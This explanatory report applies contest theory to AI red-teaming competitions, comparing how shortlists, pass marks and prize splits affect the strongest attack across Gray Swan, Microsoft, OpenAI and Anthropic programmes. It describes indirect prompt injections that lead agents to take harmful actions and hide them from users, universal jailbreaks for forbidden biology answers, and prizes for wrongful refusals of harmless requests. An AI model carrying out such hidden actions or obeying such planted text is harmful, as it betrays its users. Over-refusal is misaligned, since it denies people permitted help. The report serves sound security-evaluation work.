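# Shortlists, published cut-off scores and prizes in AI red-teaming contests: their effect on the strongest attack

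## What a red-teaming contest is and how contest theory models it

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose to find out how it fails. Developers do some of this work with their own staff and some by inviting outsiders to compete. In a red-teaming contest, an organiser gives people access to one or more AI models, lists what the models should refuse to do, and pays for attacks that make them do it anyway. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Gray Swan opened a contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

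The organizer of a red-teaming contest decides whom to admit, what to tell entrants about their rivals, and how to divide the prize money. These choices affect how hard entrants work, and so how strong the best attack is. Contest theory, a branch of economics, studies the same choices using models in which a designer sets the rules, people spend effort, and some of them win prizes. Contest theorists mostly had exams, architecture competitions and crowdsourcing websites in mind. They did not study AI red-teaming, so applying their results to it is an inference.

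### What entrants submit and what organisers want

An entry in a red-teaming challenge is usually a piece of text, which the organiser judges by the model's response. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition on Gray Swan's platform that targeted AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and take actions. Entrants wrote text for an email, web page or file that an agent would read during an ordinary task. An attack succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no hint of it. Entrants could make several attempts before asking for a judgement. The 464 entrants made 271,588 attempts, most of them trial and error that was never judged, and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded.

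Some organisers want a single very strong attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, here meaning one prompt that would defeat the model's safeguards on all five of the program's biosafety questions. A developer that has blocked thousands of weak attacks is still vulnerable if one attack that works everywhere remains. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier Gray Swan challenge with almost 2,000 participants, makes the similar point that one successful exploit can compromise an entire system.

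The same paper offers a way to measure strength. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones too, so the number of other models an attack defeats is a rough guide to how strong it is. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same pattern in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and adds that it did not hold in the other direction. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

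Variety matters more to an organiser who is building a test set or repairing a defence, because a developer learns very little from the hundredth version of a known attack. After the 2025 challenge, the researchers kept 4,700 of more than 60,000 successful attacks, with at most five for each pair of model and target behaviour. Dziemian and colleagues kept 2,679, with at most nine per pair.

A government institute or a business customer may care more about a model's overall robustness than about any particular attack. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures depend on the attackers as well as the models. Entrants chose their own targets and varied widely in experience, and in the 2025 challenge one model joined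 late, which may have inflated its rate. An organiser who wants a trustworthy measurement needs plenty of effort spread fairly evenly over the targets, rather than one brilliant attack.

### Three ways to pay

An organiser can pay by rank, by share of successes, or by bounty. The rules of the 2025 challenge, in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, combined all three in a prize pool of $171,800. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

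About half of that money, $86,000, went to entrants according to their leaderboard rank, so the prize for first place was the same whatever the winning margin. Another $45,000 went to entrants in proportion to their successful attacks, or "breaks". In an example from the rules, if entrants produced 3,000 breaks in the first two weeks, each would be worth $5 from that period's pool of $15,000. Each extra break therefore earns an entrant money but lowers the value of everyone else's breaks.

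The remaining method is the bounty, a payment for a valid finding. Gray Swan set aside $25,800 for $300 bounties, each paid to the first person to break a given model on every target behaviour of the week. Software companies have long paid for security flaws on similar terms. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) uses a model in which only the first valid report of a flaw earns money, so a later report of the same flaw earns nothing even if it is better written.

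Bounties suit a different aim from contests. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a crowd in which each person decides whether to search for something, such as a flaw in a program, and the organiser pays one of the people who find it. The organiser wants to maximise the chance that somebody finds it. In a contest for the best entry, somebody always wins, so the organiser cares about how good the winning entry is.

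Whether rank prizes reward the strongest attack depends on what the organiser ranks. Gray Swan's leaderboards counted breaks, with no extra credit for breaking the same model twice on the same behaviour. A universal jailbreak would help an entrant rank highly on such a board because it works on many behaviours, but an entrant with many narrow attacks could rank just as high.

### The rank-order contest

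In the standard model, contestants are paid by rank. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a version with every feature needed to study shortlists and published scores.

Each entrant has an ability, written x, which is a positive number. Entrants know their own ability. About their rivals they know only the distribution from which everyone's ability comes. Each then chooses a performance, written e, which is the quality of what they submit. In the main version of the model, producing performance e costs e/x. An entrant of ability 0.5 pays 2 for each unit of performance, and an entrant of ability 0.25 pays 4. (Some papers describe ability by its marginal cost instead, so that a low number means a strong entrant.) The organiser ranks the performances and awards the first prize to the highest, the second prize to the next, and so on. An entrant's payoff is

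prize won − e/x.

Contest entrants spend time and effort whether they win or lose. Economists call this structure an all-pay auction, because it resembles an auction in which every bidder pays their own bid but only the highest bidder gets the item. Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011) analyse crowdsourcing this way in *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*. The description fits red-teaming reasonably well, since someone who spends three weekends on an attack that comes second in a winner-take-all contest cannot recover that time.

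Contest theorists predict what entrants will do by finding an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no entrant can gain by changing only their own. Liu and colleagues proved that, whatever the prizes and the size of the shortlist, their model has exactly one equilibrium in which all admitted entrants follow the same rule.

A contest with two entrants illustrates this. (This example and the comparison in the next part come from putting numbers into the paper's formulas; neither appears in the paper.) Suppose there is one prize worth 1, and each entrant's ability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Suppose also that a rival of ability y submits y²/2. If you submit e, you win whenever y²/2 is less than e, which has probability √(2e). Your expected payoff is √(2e) − e/x, where x is your ability. This is largest when e = x²/2, which is the same rule your rival uses. Neither of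 you can do better by changing, so the rule is an equilibrium.

Under the rule, an entrant of ability 0.8 submits a performance of 0.32, at a cost of 0.40. She wins with probability 0.8, so her expected net gain is 0.40. Raising her performance to 0.50 would make her certain to win, but the cost would rise to 0.625 and her net gain would fall to 0.375. Lowering it to 0.18 would reduce the cost to 0.225, but her chance of winning would fall to 0.6 and her expected net gain would again be 0.375. Even if she follows the rule, she loses to a rival of ability 0.9 and still bears the 0.40 cost.

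Under the rule, performances also differ proportionally more than abilities. An entrant of ability 0.4 has half the ability of an entrant at 0.8 but submits a quarter of the performance, 0.08 compared with 0.32. The weaker entrant submits less because he is less likely to win and because each unit of performance takes him more effort.

### The best entry and the total

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how an organiser should split £100 between a first and a second prize, and proposed a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, point out that his answer was somewhat arbitrary because he never said what the organiser was trying to achieve. Contest theorists now state the objective first. The two main objectives in work on shortlists and prizes are the best entry, which is the highest single performance, and total performance,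 which is the sum of everyone's performances. Moldovanu and Sela study an organiser who maximises the total, Chawla and colleagues study one who wants the best entry, and Yoon (2014), in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, studies both.

The choice of objective can change which contest an organiser should run. Suppose ten people register for a contest with a single prize of 1, and their abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 as before. The organiser measures their abilities, admits the top two, and tells them how able the third was. Suppose instead that the organiser promises to let everyone compete, and this attracts two more registrants, making twelve. On average, the two contests would produce the following.

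| Contest | Best entry | Total performance |
|---|---|---|
| Two admitted from ten registrants | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| All twelve registrants compete | 0.46 | 0.85 |

An organiser who wants the strongest attack would choose the shortlist, which raises the best entry by about a fifth. One who values the sum of all entries would choose the open contest, though its total is only about 3% higher and the difference comes from the two extra registrants.

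Chawla and colleagues proved a limit on how far the two objectives can diverge. When the whole prize goes to the highest performance, the expected best performance is at least half of the expected total, however many people compete. In the open contest above, with twelve contestants, it is 54% of the total.

Maximising the quality of the best entry closely matches the search for one very strong attack, provided the organiser can put a number on strength. Maximising total performance is a weaker match for organisers who want many different attacks, because it adds up quality and ignores repetition, so ten copies of one good attack count ten times. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025) lists other objectives that theorists have studied, including the combined effort of the top few entrants, the number of participants, and the number who exceed a set level of effort.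 The list includes neither variety nor the accuracy of a robustness measurement. Results about total performance can therefore help predict how much work a red-teaming challenge will attract, but they are much less help in predicting how varied the attacks will be.

### Cut-off scores, pass marks and leaderboard scores

In the shortlist example, the organiser told the two admitted entrants the third registrant's ability score. This is the cut-off score, meaning the ability score of the best entrant left off the shortlist. The organiser announces it before anyone submits anything. From it, each admitted entrant learns that every remaining rival has a higher score.

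A pass mark is a fixed standard that a submission must meet to count or earn a prize. Chawla and colleagues give the example of the Netflix challenge, which required entries to beat the company's own recommendation algorithm by 10%. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an automated judge scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and an attack passed only if every score was above 7.

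Unlike a pass mark, a shortlist's cut-off score sets no minimum standard for what entrants submit once they are on the shortlist. In the two-person shortlist above, if the cut-off score is 0.7, an entrant of ability 0.9 submits a performance of about 0.53, and one whose ability is barely above 0.7 submits almost nothing. With a pass mark, that second entrant would have to reach the standard to win a prize.

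A live leaderboard score, by contrast, shows the performances of people who are still competing, and it changes as they submit. The basic model does not include such a score, because everyone in it chooses a performance once, without seeing what the others have done. *Optimal grading contests* (Goel, 2022) uses "leaderboard-with-cutoff" for a grading scheme that reveals the ranks of the top performers and groups everyone else together. That cutoff applies to results after the contest, not to admission.

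### What the model assumes

Real challenges may break four of the model's assumptions, and the theory's advice is only as good as they are.

- The organiser knows each entrant's ability before the contest. Liu and colleagues have in mind platforms such as Kaggle, which hosts data-science contests and where organisers can look up the ratings of everyone who registers. Red-teaming talent may be harder to spot on paper. According to Kahn, the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.
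- Performance follows from effort without luck. Once an entrant has chosen how much to spend, the quality of the entry is certain. An older line of work, which Moldovanu and Sela trace to Lazear and Rosen in 1981, treats output as partly random. That sounds closer to the experience of someone who tries hundreds of attacks and finds that one of them works.
- The ranking is exact, so the better entry always finishes higher. In practice judges make mistakes, which is why Gray Swan let entrants appeal to human experts against the verdicts of its automated judges. Scores can also be too coarse to separate good entries. The leaderboards in the 2025 challenge broke ties by speed.
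- The number of entrants is fixed, and nobody stays away because of the rules. Moldovanu and Sela themselves warn that their assumption of independent abilities is problematic in some models where people choose whether to enter. For red-teaming the supply of entrants is a practical worry. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people both able and willing to attack frontier models has become smaller as the work has become more technical.

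## How current AI red-teaming programmes admit, score and pay attackers

Most organisers in 2025 and 2026 chose one of two designs. Some let anyone enter, counted successful attacks and split the money among dozens of people. Others admitted a vetted group and offered a large sum to whoever first found a universal jailbreak. No programme described below follows the theorists' model closely.

### Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge

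Anyone could register for this contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Entrants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios, each of which gave the model a role, some simulated tools and rules to follow. In one, the model was a medical clerk, and the entrant had to make it disclose another patient's records. Gray Swan hid the models' names, released the scenarios in four weekly waves and banned automated tools. Entrants had to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the event.

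Gray Swan paid $86,000 by rank across several leaderboards. In each of the first two waves, the top 40 entrants shared $10,500. The top 60 in the third wave shared $20,000, and the top 100 overall shared $45,000. Besides the proportional shares and first-break bounties, the company set aside $10,000 for people who found harmless requests that the models wrongly refused, and $5,000 for newcomers, split into $100 for each of the first 50 to achieve a break.

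The overall leaderboard paid little extra for coming first. Gray Swan (2025) reports that first place earned $2,000, second $1,750, third $1,500, fourth $1,250 and fifth $1,000, while the next five earned $500 each. First prize was about 4% of the money on that leaderboard and just over 1% of the whole $171,800 prize pool, all of which would have gone to the leader in a winner-take-all contest.

The best entrants earned more from the other prizes than from the overall leaderboard. The winner earned $7,332 in total, but the entrant in fourth place earned $9,262, the most of anyone in the top ten. Together the top ten earned about $53,700, or 31% of the pool. Cash prizes went to 161 people, roughly one in twelve of the almost 2,000 participants.

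The top five entrants each finished with 924 breaks, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Five people are unlikely to reach the same number by chance, so 924 was probably the maximum available. The 22 models and 44 behaviours make 968 possible pairs, but two models joined late, which may explain the lower maximum. If 924 was the maximum, the number of breaks could not separate the strongest entrants, and the $1,000 gap between first and fifth place rewarded only speed.

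Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 1.47% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode to 6.49% against Llama 3.3 70B. One model received almost 119,000 attempts, while OpenAI's o3, which was added near the end, received about 14,000.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports that attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. (These averages must use a different denominator from the rates above, since both are higher than the overall rate of about 3%.) The researchers later ran their 4,700 selected attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

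A few attacks generalised much better than the rest. One template, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded against Gemini 1.5 Flash on 58% of the behaviours tested and against Llama 3.3 70B on 33%. The paper also found little consistent relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack.

### The indirect prompt injection contest

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported on a smaller competition, with 464 participants and a $40,000 prize pool. It tested indirect prompt injections, which are attacks hidden in what an agent reads. Entrants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, though the researchers left four pilot scenarios out of the final results.

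In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to satisfy both a program that checked for the harmful action and a language model that scored the agent's reply on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model. The researchers chose the pass mark from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on data from this one. They counted each attack as a success or a failure, so a reply that scored 8 on each criterion counted the same as one that scored 10.

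Passing also depended partly on luck, because each submission ran only once. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though attacks on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to break, worked again at least half the time.

#### A few people did most of the work

The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions and successes. With 8,648 successes in total, that is an average of about 152 for each of the top 50 and between two and three for each of the other 414.

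On these numbers, an organiser who had admitted only those 50 people would have lost about an eighth of the successes. To get that result from a shortlist, an organiser would need to know in advance who would do well, but the researchers identified the top 50 only after the contest. The estimate also assumes that those 50 would have worked just as hard against a smaller field, and contest theory gives reasons to expect otherwise.

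The most general attacks came from even fewer people. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and described five. Four of these groups each came entirely from one person, a different person each time. The largest group contained 63 submissions and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

These four people may matter more than the other 460 to an organiser who wants the strongest attack. A shortlist that left out one of them could have lost a whole family of attacks, even if it kept nearly all of the total.

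#### Successes grew in line with attempts

For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Dziemian (2026) wrote in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that more effort always produced more successful attacks, with no sign of a plateau.

This is good evidence that more effort brings more successes, at least over the range observed, but much weaker evidence about the best attack. The researchers removed exact duplicates but still counted a slightly reworded copy as a new success. For some models, successes sped up at about the time someone discovered a widely applicable template, which suggests that part of the growth came from reusing good ideas. Entrants also got new scenarios to attack during the contest.

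A simple count of successes is a poor guide to how strong an entrant's attacks are, because some models are much harder to beat than others. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The researchers took a sample of 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other competition models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An entrant with one success against Opus 4.5 had probably found a stronger attack than an entrant with several successes against Qwen3 VL.

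### Other ways Gray Swan has divided the money

Dziemian and colleagues do not say how the $40,000 was split. Gray Swan used a pool of the same size in a separate, undated contest against five chat models, and its rules for that one are detailed:

- $10,000 went to the 20 entrants with the most successful jailbreaks, at $500 each. Finishing first paid no more than finishing twentieth.
- $15,000 went on proportional shares, with $3,000 set aside for each model.
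- $10,000 rewarded speed, for entrants who broke every model at least once.
- $5,000 went to newcomers, at $100 each for the first 50 to succeed.

Setting aside a fixed amount for each model gives entrants more reason to attack harder models, because fewer successes share the money. If each model has a $3,000 pool, a success is worth $10 when entrants break the model 300 times and $100 when they break a tougher one only 30 times. The 2025 agent challenge instead pooled successes across all models, so breaking the weakest model earned the same share as breaking the strongest. Separate pools still pay for the number of successes rather than the quality of any one attack.

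The speed prize followed a formula. The nth person to qualify received

max(50, 1000 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ + T/5) dollars,

where T is the number of minutes since the previous payout. The first part of the formula shrinks by 15% with each successive winner. The second part grows by $12 for every hour that nobody qualifies. If the fifth person qualified a day after the fourth, for example, she would receive $522 plus $288, or $810. The prize therefore rose automatically when the task turned out to be hard, which spared the organiser from having to guess the right price in advance.

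Gray Swan's *Dangerous Reasoning Challenge*, held in May 2025, offered $7,500 to the top 20 entrants in each of two paid waves, plus $2,500 per wave in bounties for the first person to break a model on every behaviour. Entrants could see the judge's criteria and detailed scores, whereas in many contests they learn only whether they passed.

The October 2026 contest had by far the largest prize pool of these, at $300,000. Kahn reports that it was another indirect prompt injection contest, with new scenarios each week until 2 November, but he does not give the prize split. Every model on the public platform has its safeguards in place. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes on models without safeguards. It admits only vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements to these private contests.

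### A contest paid only by rank

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge, which opened in December 2024, is the closest real example of the standard rank-order contest. Teams attacked an AI email assistant through a series of levels. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) lists prizes of $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for the top four teams and nothing for the rest. First place received 40% of the pool, about nine times the winner's share of the prize pool for Gray Swan's overall leaderboard.

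Microsoft's scoring also gave some weight to strength, awarding more points for harder levels and ranking teams by their total. Ties among the top four were broken by the average time at which each team first solved its levels. Under these rules, a team that could beat a difficult defence had an advantage over one that could beat only easy defences, unlike on a leaderboard that counted every break equally.

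The challenge still departed from the model in some ways. It had a live scoreboard, and Microsoft reserved the right to extend the contest if too few teams had solved the levels. According to *LLMail-Inject* (2025), 839 people took part and submitted 208,095 distinct attack prompts. A total pool of $10,000 was enough to attract all that work, so money cannot have been the only motive. (The winners were also invited to present at an academic conference.)

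Some contests choose winners without a leaderboard. OpenAI's 2025 hackathon on its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b drew more than 600 submissions and had ten winning teams. One of them, Holistic AI (2025), received $50,000 for a project that included a tool for tracing how AI agents fail. Events like this reward good research, which may not include a strong attack.

### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

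For biological risks, OpenAI pays mainly for universal jailbreaks. Its *Bio bug bounty*, announced in July 2025, offered $25,000 to the first person to use a single prompt to get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions from a fresh chat. It offered another $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same rewards a month later but also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. By the GPT-5.5 round in April 2026, OpenAI had reduced the number of questions to five and no longer listed the $10,000 prize. In every round, OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success at its discretion.

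OpenAI changed the programme in July 2026. Its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) describes an ongoing private programme that covers GPT-5.6 and later models and pays $50,000, up from $25,000. GPT-5.5 remained in scope until 27 July, at the higher rate. None of these announcements names a winner, so they don't show whether the larger reward has produced a stronger attack.

Entrants in these rounds must pass two filters, admission and the pass mark. OpenAI invites people from a list of trusted biology red-teamers and also takes applications, which ask for a name, an affiliation and experience. Everyone admitted signs a non-disclosure agreement. The pass mark requires an answer to every question, so someone who gets four answers out of five is not guaranteed payment, however original the attack.

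The incentives here differ from those in a contest for the best entry. An entrant whose prompt already clears the pass mark gains nothing by improving it and has good reason to submit it before anyone else does. An entrant who doubts that a universal jailbreak exists may not start at all, because the closest attempt is not guaranteed a prize.

#### Anthropic's invited and public tests

Anthropic has run both invitation-only and open tests of its constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants in an invitation-only test spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break a prototype. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

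In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version of its Constitutional Classifiers system to the public for about a week. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight levels of questions. Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. The other 335 received nothing for their time, much as losing bidders in an all-pay auction must still pay their bids.

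The invited group found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's prototype, but shortly afterwards the public group found one in the next version. The two tests differed in too many other ways to show whether open entry works better than invitation. Anthropic had changed the classifiers between them, partly because the prototype refused too many harmless requests. The questions and rewards were also different, and the public group was larger.

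### Selected teams and routes into private work

Amazon limited entry to its Nova AI Challenge more strictly, to ten selected university teams. Five teams attacked AI coding assistants and five defended them. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes a series of tournaments in which attackers and defenders competed directly in multi-turn conversations.

In this format, whether an attack succeeds depends on the defender as well as the attacker. If defenders improve between tournaments, an attack that won earlier may fail later, so attacking teams have reason to keep looking for new ones. Real attackers are in a similar position when a developer updates its safeguards. Because the defenders vary, the results are harder to compare with those of a contest in which every entrant attacks the same fixed models.

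Some open contests help organisers choose people for closed ones. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), run with the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box, offered $100,000 in cash and other prizes and welcomed both first-time competitors and professionals. Gray Swan said it would consider the top performers for private work with AI developers and other companies. In the 2025 agent challenge, Gray Swan and UK AISI offered the top ten fast-tracked job interviews. Such opportunities depend on rank and could be worth more to an entrant than a $500 prize, so the total rewards rose more steeply near the top than the cash prizes did.

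People who register for an open contest may not compete. A 2025 event run by Hack The Box and the bug-bounty company HackerOne had 504 registrants but only 217 active participants. When more than half drop out, entrants can only guess how many rivals they face, whereas the standard model treats that number as fixed.

The table below compares the programmes that have published the most about their rules and results.

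| Programme | Who could enter | What counted as success | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan agent challenge, 2025 | Anyone | Breaking a model on a behaviour, counted once per pair | $171,800, about half by rank and the rest by shares, first breaks and smaller prizes | About 62,000 breaks; top five tied |
| Microsoft LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | Teams, in a public contest | Solving levels, with more points for harder ones | $10,000 to the top four teams | 208,095 distinct prompts from 839 people |
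| Gray Swan indirect prompt injection contest, reported 2026 | Anyone | Harmful action, usually with every reply score above 7 | $40,000 | 8,648 successes from 464 people |
| Anthropic invited test | Invited participants | One jailbreak that answers all ten questions | Up to $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic public test, 2025 | Anyone | Passing all eight levels | $55,000 paid in total | Four people passed; one universal jailbreak |
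| OpenAI bio bounties, 2025–26 | Vetted invitees and applicants | One prompt that answers every question | $25,000, later $50,000 | No winner named in the announcements |

### Shortlists and cut-off scores in practice

Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic's invited test and Gray Swan's private contests all restricted entry. None of them is known to have used a shortlist in the theorists' sense, one based on ability alone. OpenAI asks about experience, which may indicate ability, but it also needs people it can trust with dangerous biological information. It could therefore admit a mediocre attacker over a brilliant one.

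OpenAI also admitted applicants on a rolling basis, so someone not accepted into the first group for the GPT-5.5 round could still join a later group. This makes it hard to identify the best excluded entrant, because who that is may change while others are already working. A published cut-off score would need a clear closing date, or at least separate groups that each compete for their own prize.

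None of the published rules and announcements described here includes a cut-off score. Their thresholds are either pass marks for attacks or the lowest ranks that win prize money, such as hundredth place on Gray Swan's overall leaderboard.

Gray Swan is probably the best placed to publish a cut-off score, because it has leaderboards from several contests and the rules of its five-model contest mention a rating that gives an entrant 10 points for each behaviour broken. It could invite the 50 highest-rated applicants to a private contest and tell them the rating of the fifty-first. However, such a rating would partly measure time spent on the platform, and an entrant with hundreds of easy successes could outrank someone who had found one exceptional attack.

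The published reports on these programmes contain no experiment that compares shortlists of different sizes. A proper comparison would hold the models, tasks and prize money constant, assign comparable groups of entrants to smaller and larger fields, and measure the best attack from each. Data from the public contests could help to plan one. CAISI received data from the indirect prompt injection contest and said it would use them to give feedback on the design of future red-teaming competitions.

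## How dividing the prize money affects the best entry and the total

In the standard model, an organiser who wants the strongest attack should put all the money on first place. The same holds in most variants of the model that theorists have studied. If the organiser wants the most work in total, the best split depends on how quickly the burden on entrants grows as they work more, and on what they know about each other.

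### An open contest with one prize

Suppose n people enter, their abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest performance wins a prize of 1. As before, a performance of e costs e/x for an entrant of ability x.

To find the equilibrium, suppose that everyone follows the same rule, b, and that abler entrants submit more. An entrant of ability x could copy the submission of someone with ability z, which is b(z). She would then win if all n − 1 rivals had abilities below z, which has probability zⁿ⁻¹. Her expected payoff would be

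zⁿ⁻¹ − b(z)/x.

If she raises z slightly, her chance of winning grows at the rate (n − 1)zⁿ⁻² and her cost grows at the rate b′(z)/x. In equilibrium she does best by following the rule for her own ability, so the two rates must be equal when z = x. This gives b′(x) = (n − 1)xⁿ⁻¹. Someone with no ability submits nothing, so b(0) = 0, and integrating from there gives

b(x) = ((n − 1)/n) xⁿ.

With two entrants this is x²/2, the rule in the earlier example. With ten it is 0.9x¹⁰, which rises steeply with ability. An entrant of ability 0.9 submits 0.31 and an entrant of ability 0.8 submits 0.10. An entrant of ability 0.5 submits less than 0.001, because the chance of being the most able of the ten is only 1 in 512.

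Averaging b(x) over all abilities and multiplying by n gives an expected total of (n − 1)/(n + 1). Averaging b(x) over the distribution of the strongest entrant's ability gives an expected best entry of (n − 1)/(2n). With ten entrants, the expected total is 9/11, or about 0.82, and the expected best entry is 0.45.

Doubling the field to twenty raises the total to 0.90 but the best entry only to 0.475, and the expected best entry can't exceed 0.5 however many people enter. With other spreads of ability, extra entrants can even make the best entry worse. In an example from Yoon, where most entrants are strong and half are above 0.89, the expected best entry falls from 0.54 with two entrants to 0.51 with ten. Each extra rival lowers everyone's chance of winning, so entrants put in less effort, and this outweighs the better odds of attracting someone exceptional.

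### Why the gaps between prizes matter

With several prizes, entrants respond to the differences between adjacent prizes. Write v₁ for the first prize, v₂ for the second, and so on. Yoon shows that, with linear costs, an entrant of ability x submits

b(x) = (v₁ − v₂)W₁(x) + (v₂ − v₃)W₂(x) + … + (vₙ₋₁ − vₙ)Wₙ₋₁(x).

Here Wₖ(x) is the average ability of the kth-strongest rival, with that ability counted as zero when it exceeds x. To move from place k + 1 to place k, an entrant must overtake the kth-strongest rival, and she gains only the difference between the two prizes.

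If a contest has two entrants and prizes of 0.6 and 0.4, each entrant is sure of at least 0.4, so they compete exactly as hard as they would for a single prize of 0.2.

A prize for last place therefore creates no incentive. Since nobody should earn less for finishing higher, paying 0.05 to the last of ten entrants means paying at least 0.05 to all of them, which uses half the budget. If the other half goes to the winner, the best entry and the total both fall by half, to about 0.23 and 0.41.

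The table shows what different splits would produce with ten entrants, linear costs and evenly spread abilities. (The figures come from putting numbers into Yoon's formulas and do not appear in the paper.)

| Division of the prize money | Best entry | Total performance |
|---|---|---|
| All to first place | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 75% and 25%, Galton's ratio | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Two equal prizes | 0.31 | 0.73 |
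| 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, as in LLMail-Inject | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Five equal prizes | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Nine equal prizes | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Dividing the prize money reduces the best entry much more than the total. Moving from one prize to two equal ones lowers the best entry by 32% and the total by 11%.

Moldovanu and Sela proved that a single prize maximises total performance, whatever the spread of abilities, if each extra unit of performance takes no more effort than the one before (linear or concave costs). A larger first prize makes everyone work harder. A larger second prize encourages weaker entrants, who are more likely to come second than first, but it also makes missing first place less of a loss for the strongest. Goel finds the same pattern for every prize between first and last, so whether a larger middle prize raises or lowers the total depends on how abilities are spread. With linear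 or concave costs, however, adding the same money to the first prize always raises the total more.

The case for a single prize is even stronger when the goal is the best entry, because only the strongest entrant's effort counts. Chawla and colleagues proved that a single prize is best for this goal when costs are linear. Their example was TopCoder, a programming site that gave two thirds of the reward to the best submission and one third to the runner-up, and they showed that giving everything to the winner would produce a better winning entry. Yoon extended the result to concave costs.

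With a single prize, the best entry makes up 55% of the total when there are ten entrants, and its share approaches one half as the field grows. Chawla and colleagues' guarantee of at least half therefore cannot be improved. The guarantee does not hold when the money is divided among several prizes. With five equal prizes, for example, the best entry makes up about a fifth of the total.

All these results assume a fixed number of entrants. *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (2012) finds that a single prize still produces the best top entry when people choose whether to enter. In the model of *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014), where taking part has a cost, a single prize may not be optimal, but its top entry is always at least a third as good as the best that any contest could achieve.

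### When each improvement costs more than the last

Costs may also be convex, meaning that each extra unit of performance demands more of an entrant than the one before. Red-teaming could work this way if entrants use up their easy ideas first, or if a tenth evening of work is harder to spare than a second. The evidence from real contests is thin. In the indirect prompt injection contest, successes grew in line with attempts, which looks more like linear costs, but an attempt late in the contest may have taken much more thought than an early one.

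Convex costs, where each further gain in performance takes more effort than the last, strengthen the case for several prizes if the organiser wants a high total. Several prizes encourage weaker entrants, who can improve a lot with little extra effort, and discourage the strongest, whose performance falls by less because each gain at their level takes more effort.

Moldovanu and Sela work through a contest with three entrants whose costs rise with the square of their performance. The total is highest when the first prize is about 63% of the money and the second about 37%. Compared with a single prize, this split raises the total by about 4% but lowers the expected best entry by about 12%. (The two percentages come from integrating the paper's formulas numerically.)

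Dividing the prize money can raise the total more in larger contests. *Optimal Contests with Incomplete Information and Convex Effort Costs* (Zhang, 2023) gives the exact condition under which a single prize maximises the total. With squared costs and evenly spread abilities, a single prize is best for up to four entrants but not for five or more. Zhang also proved that a single prize never maximises the total in a large enough contest, provided the first small amount of performance takes almost no effort. Open red-teaming challenges have hundreds of entrants, so if their costs are convex in this way, an organiser who wants a high total should probably award several prizes.

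For ten entrants with squared costs, Zhang's solution gives seven prizes of roughly 40%, 27%, 17%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 0.5% of the money. The first four are close to Microsoft's split for LLMail-Inject. Compared with a single prize, these seven raise the expected total from 1.58 to 1.83 and lower the expected best entry from 0.63 to 0.46. The split becomes more even as the number of entrants grows. With 100 entrants, first place would receive only 4%.

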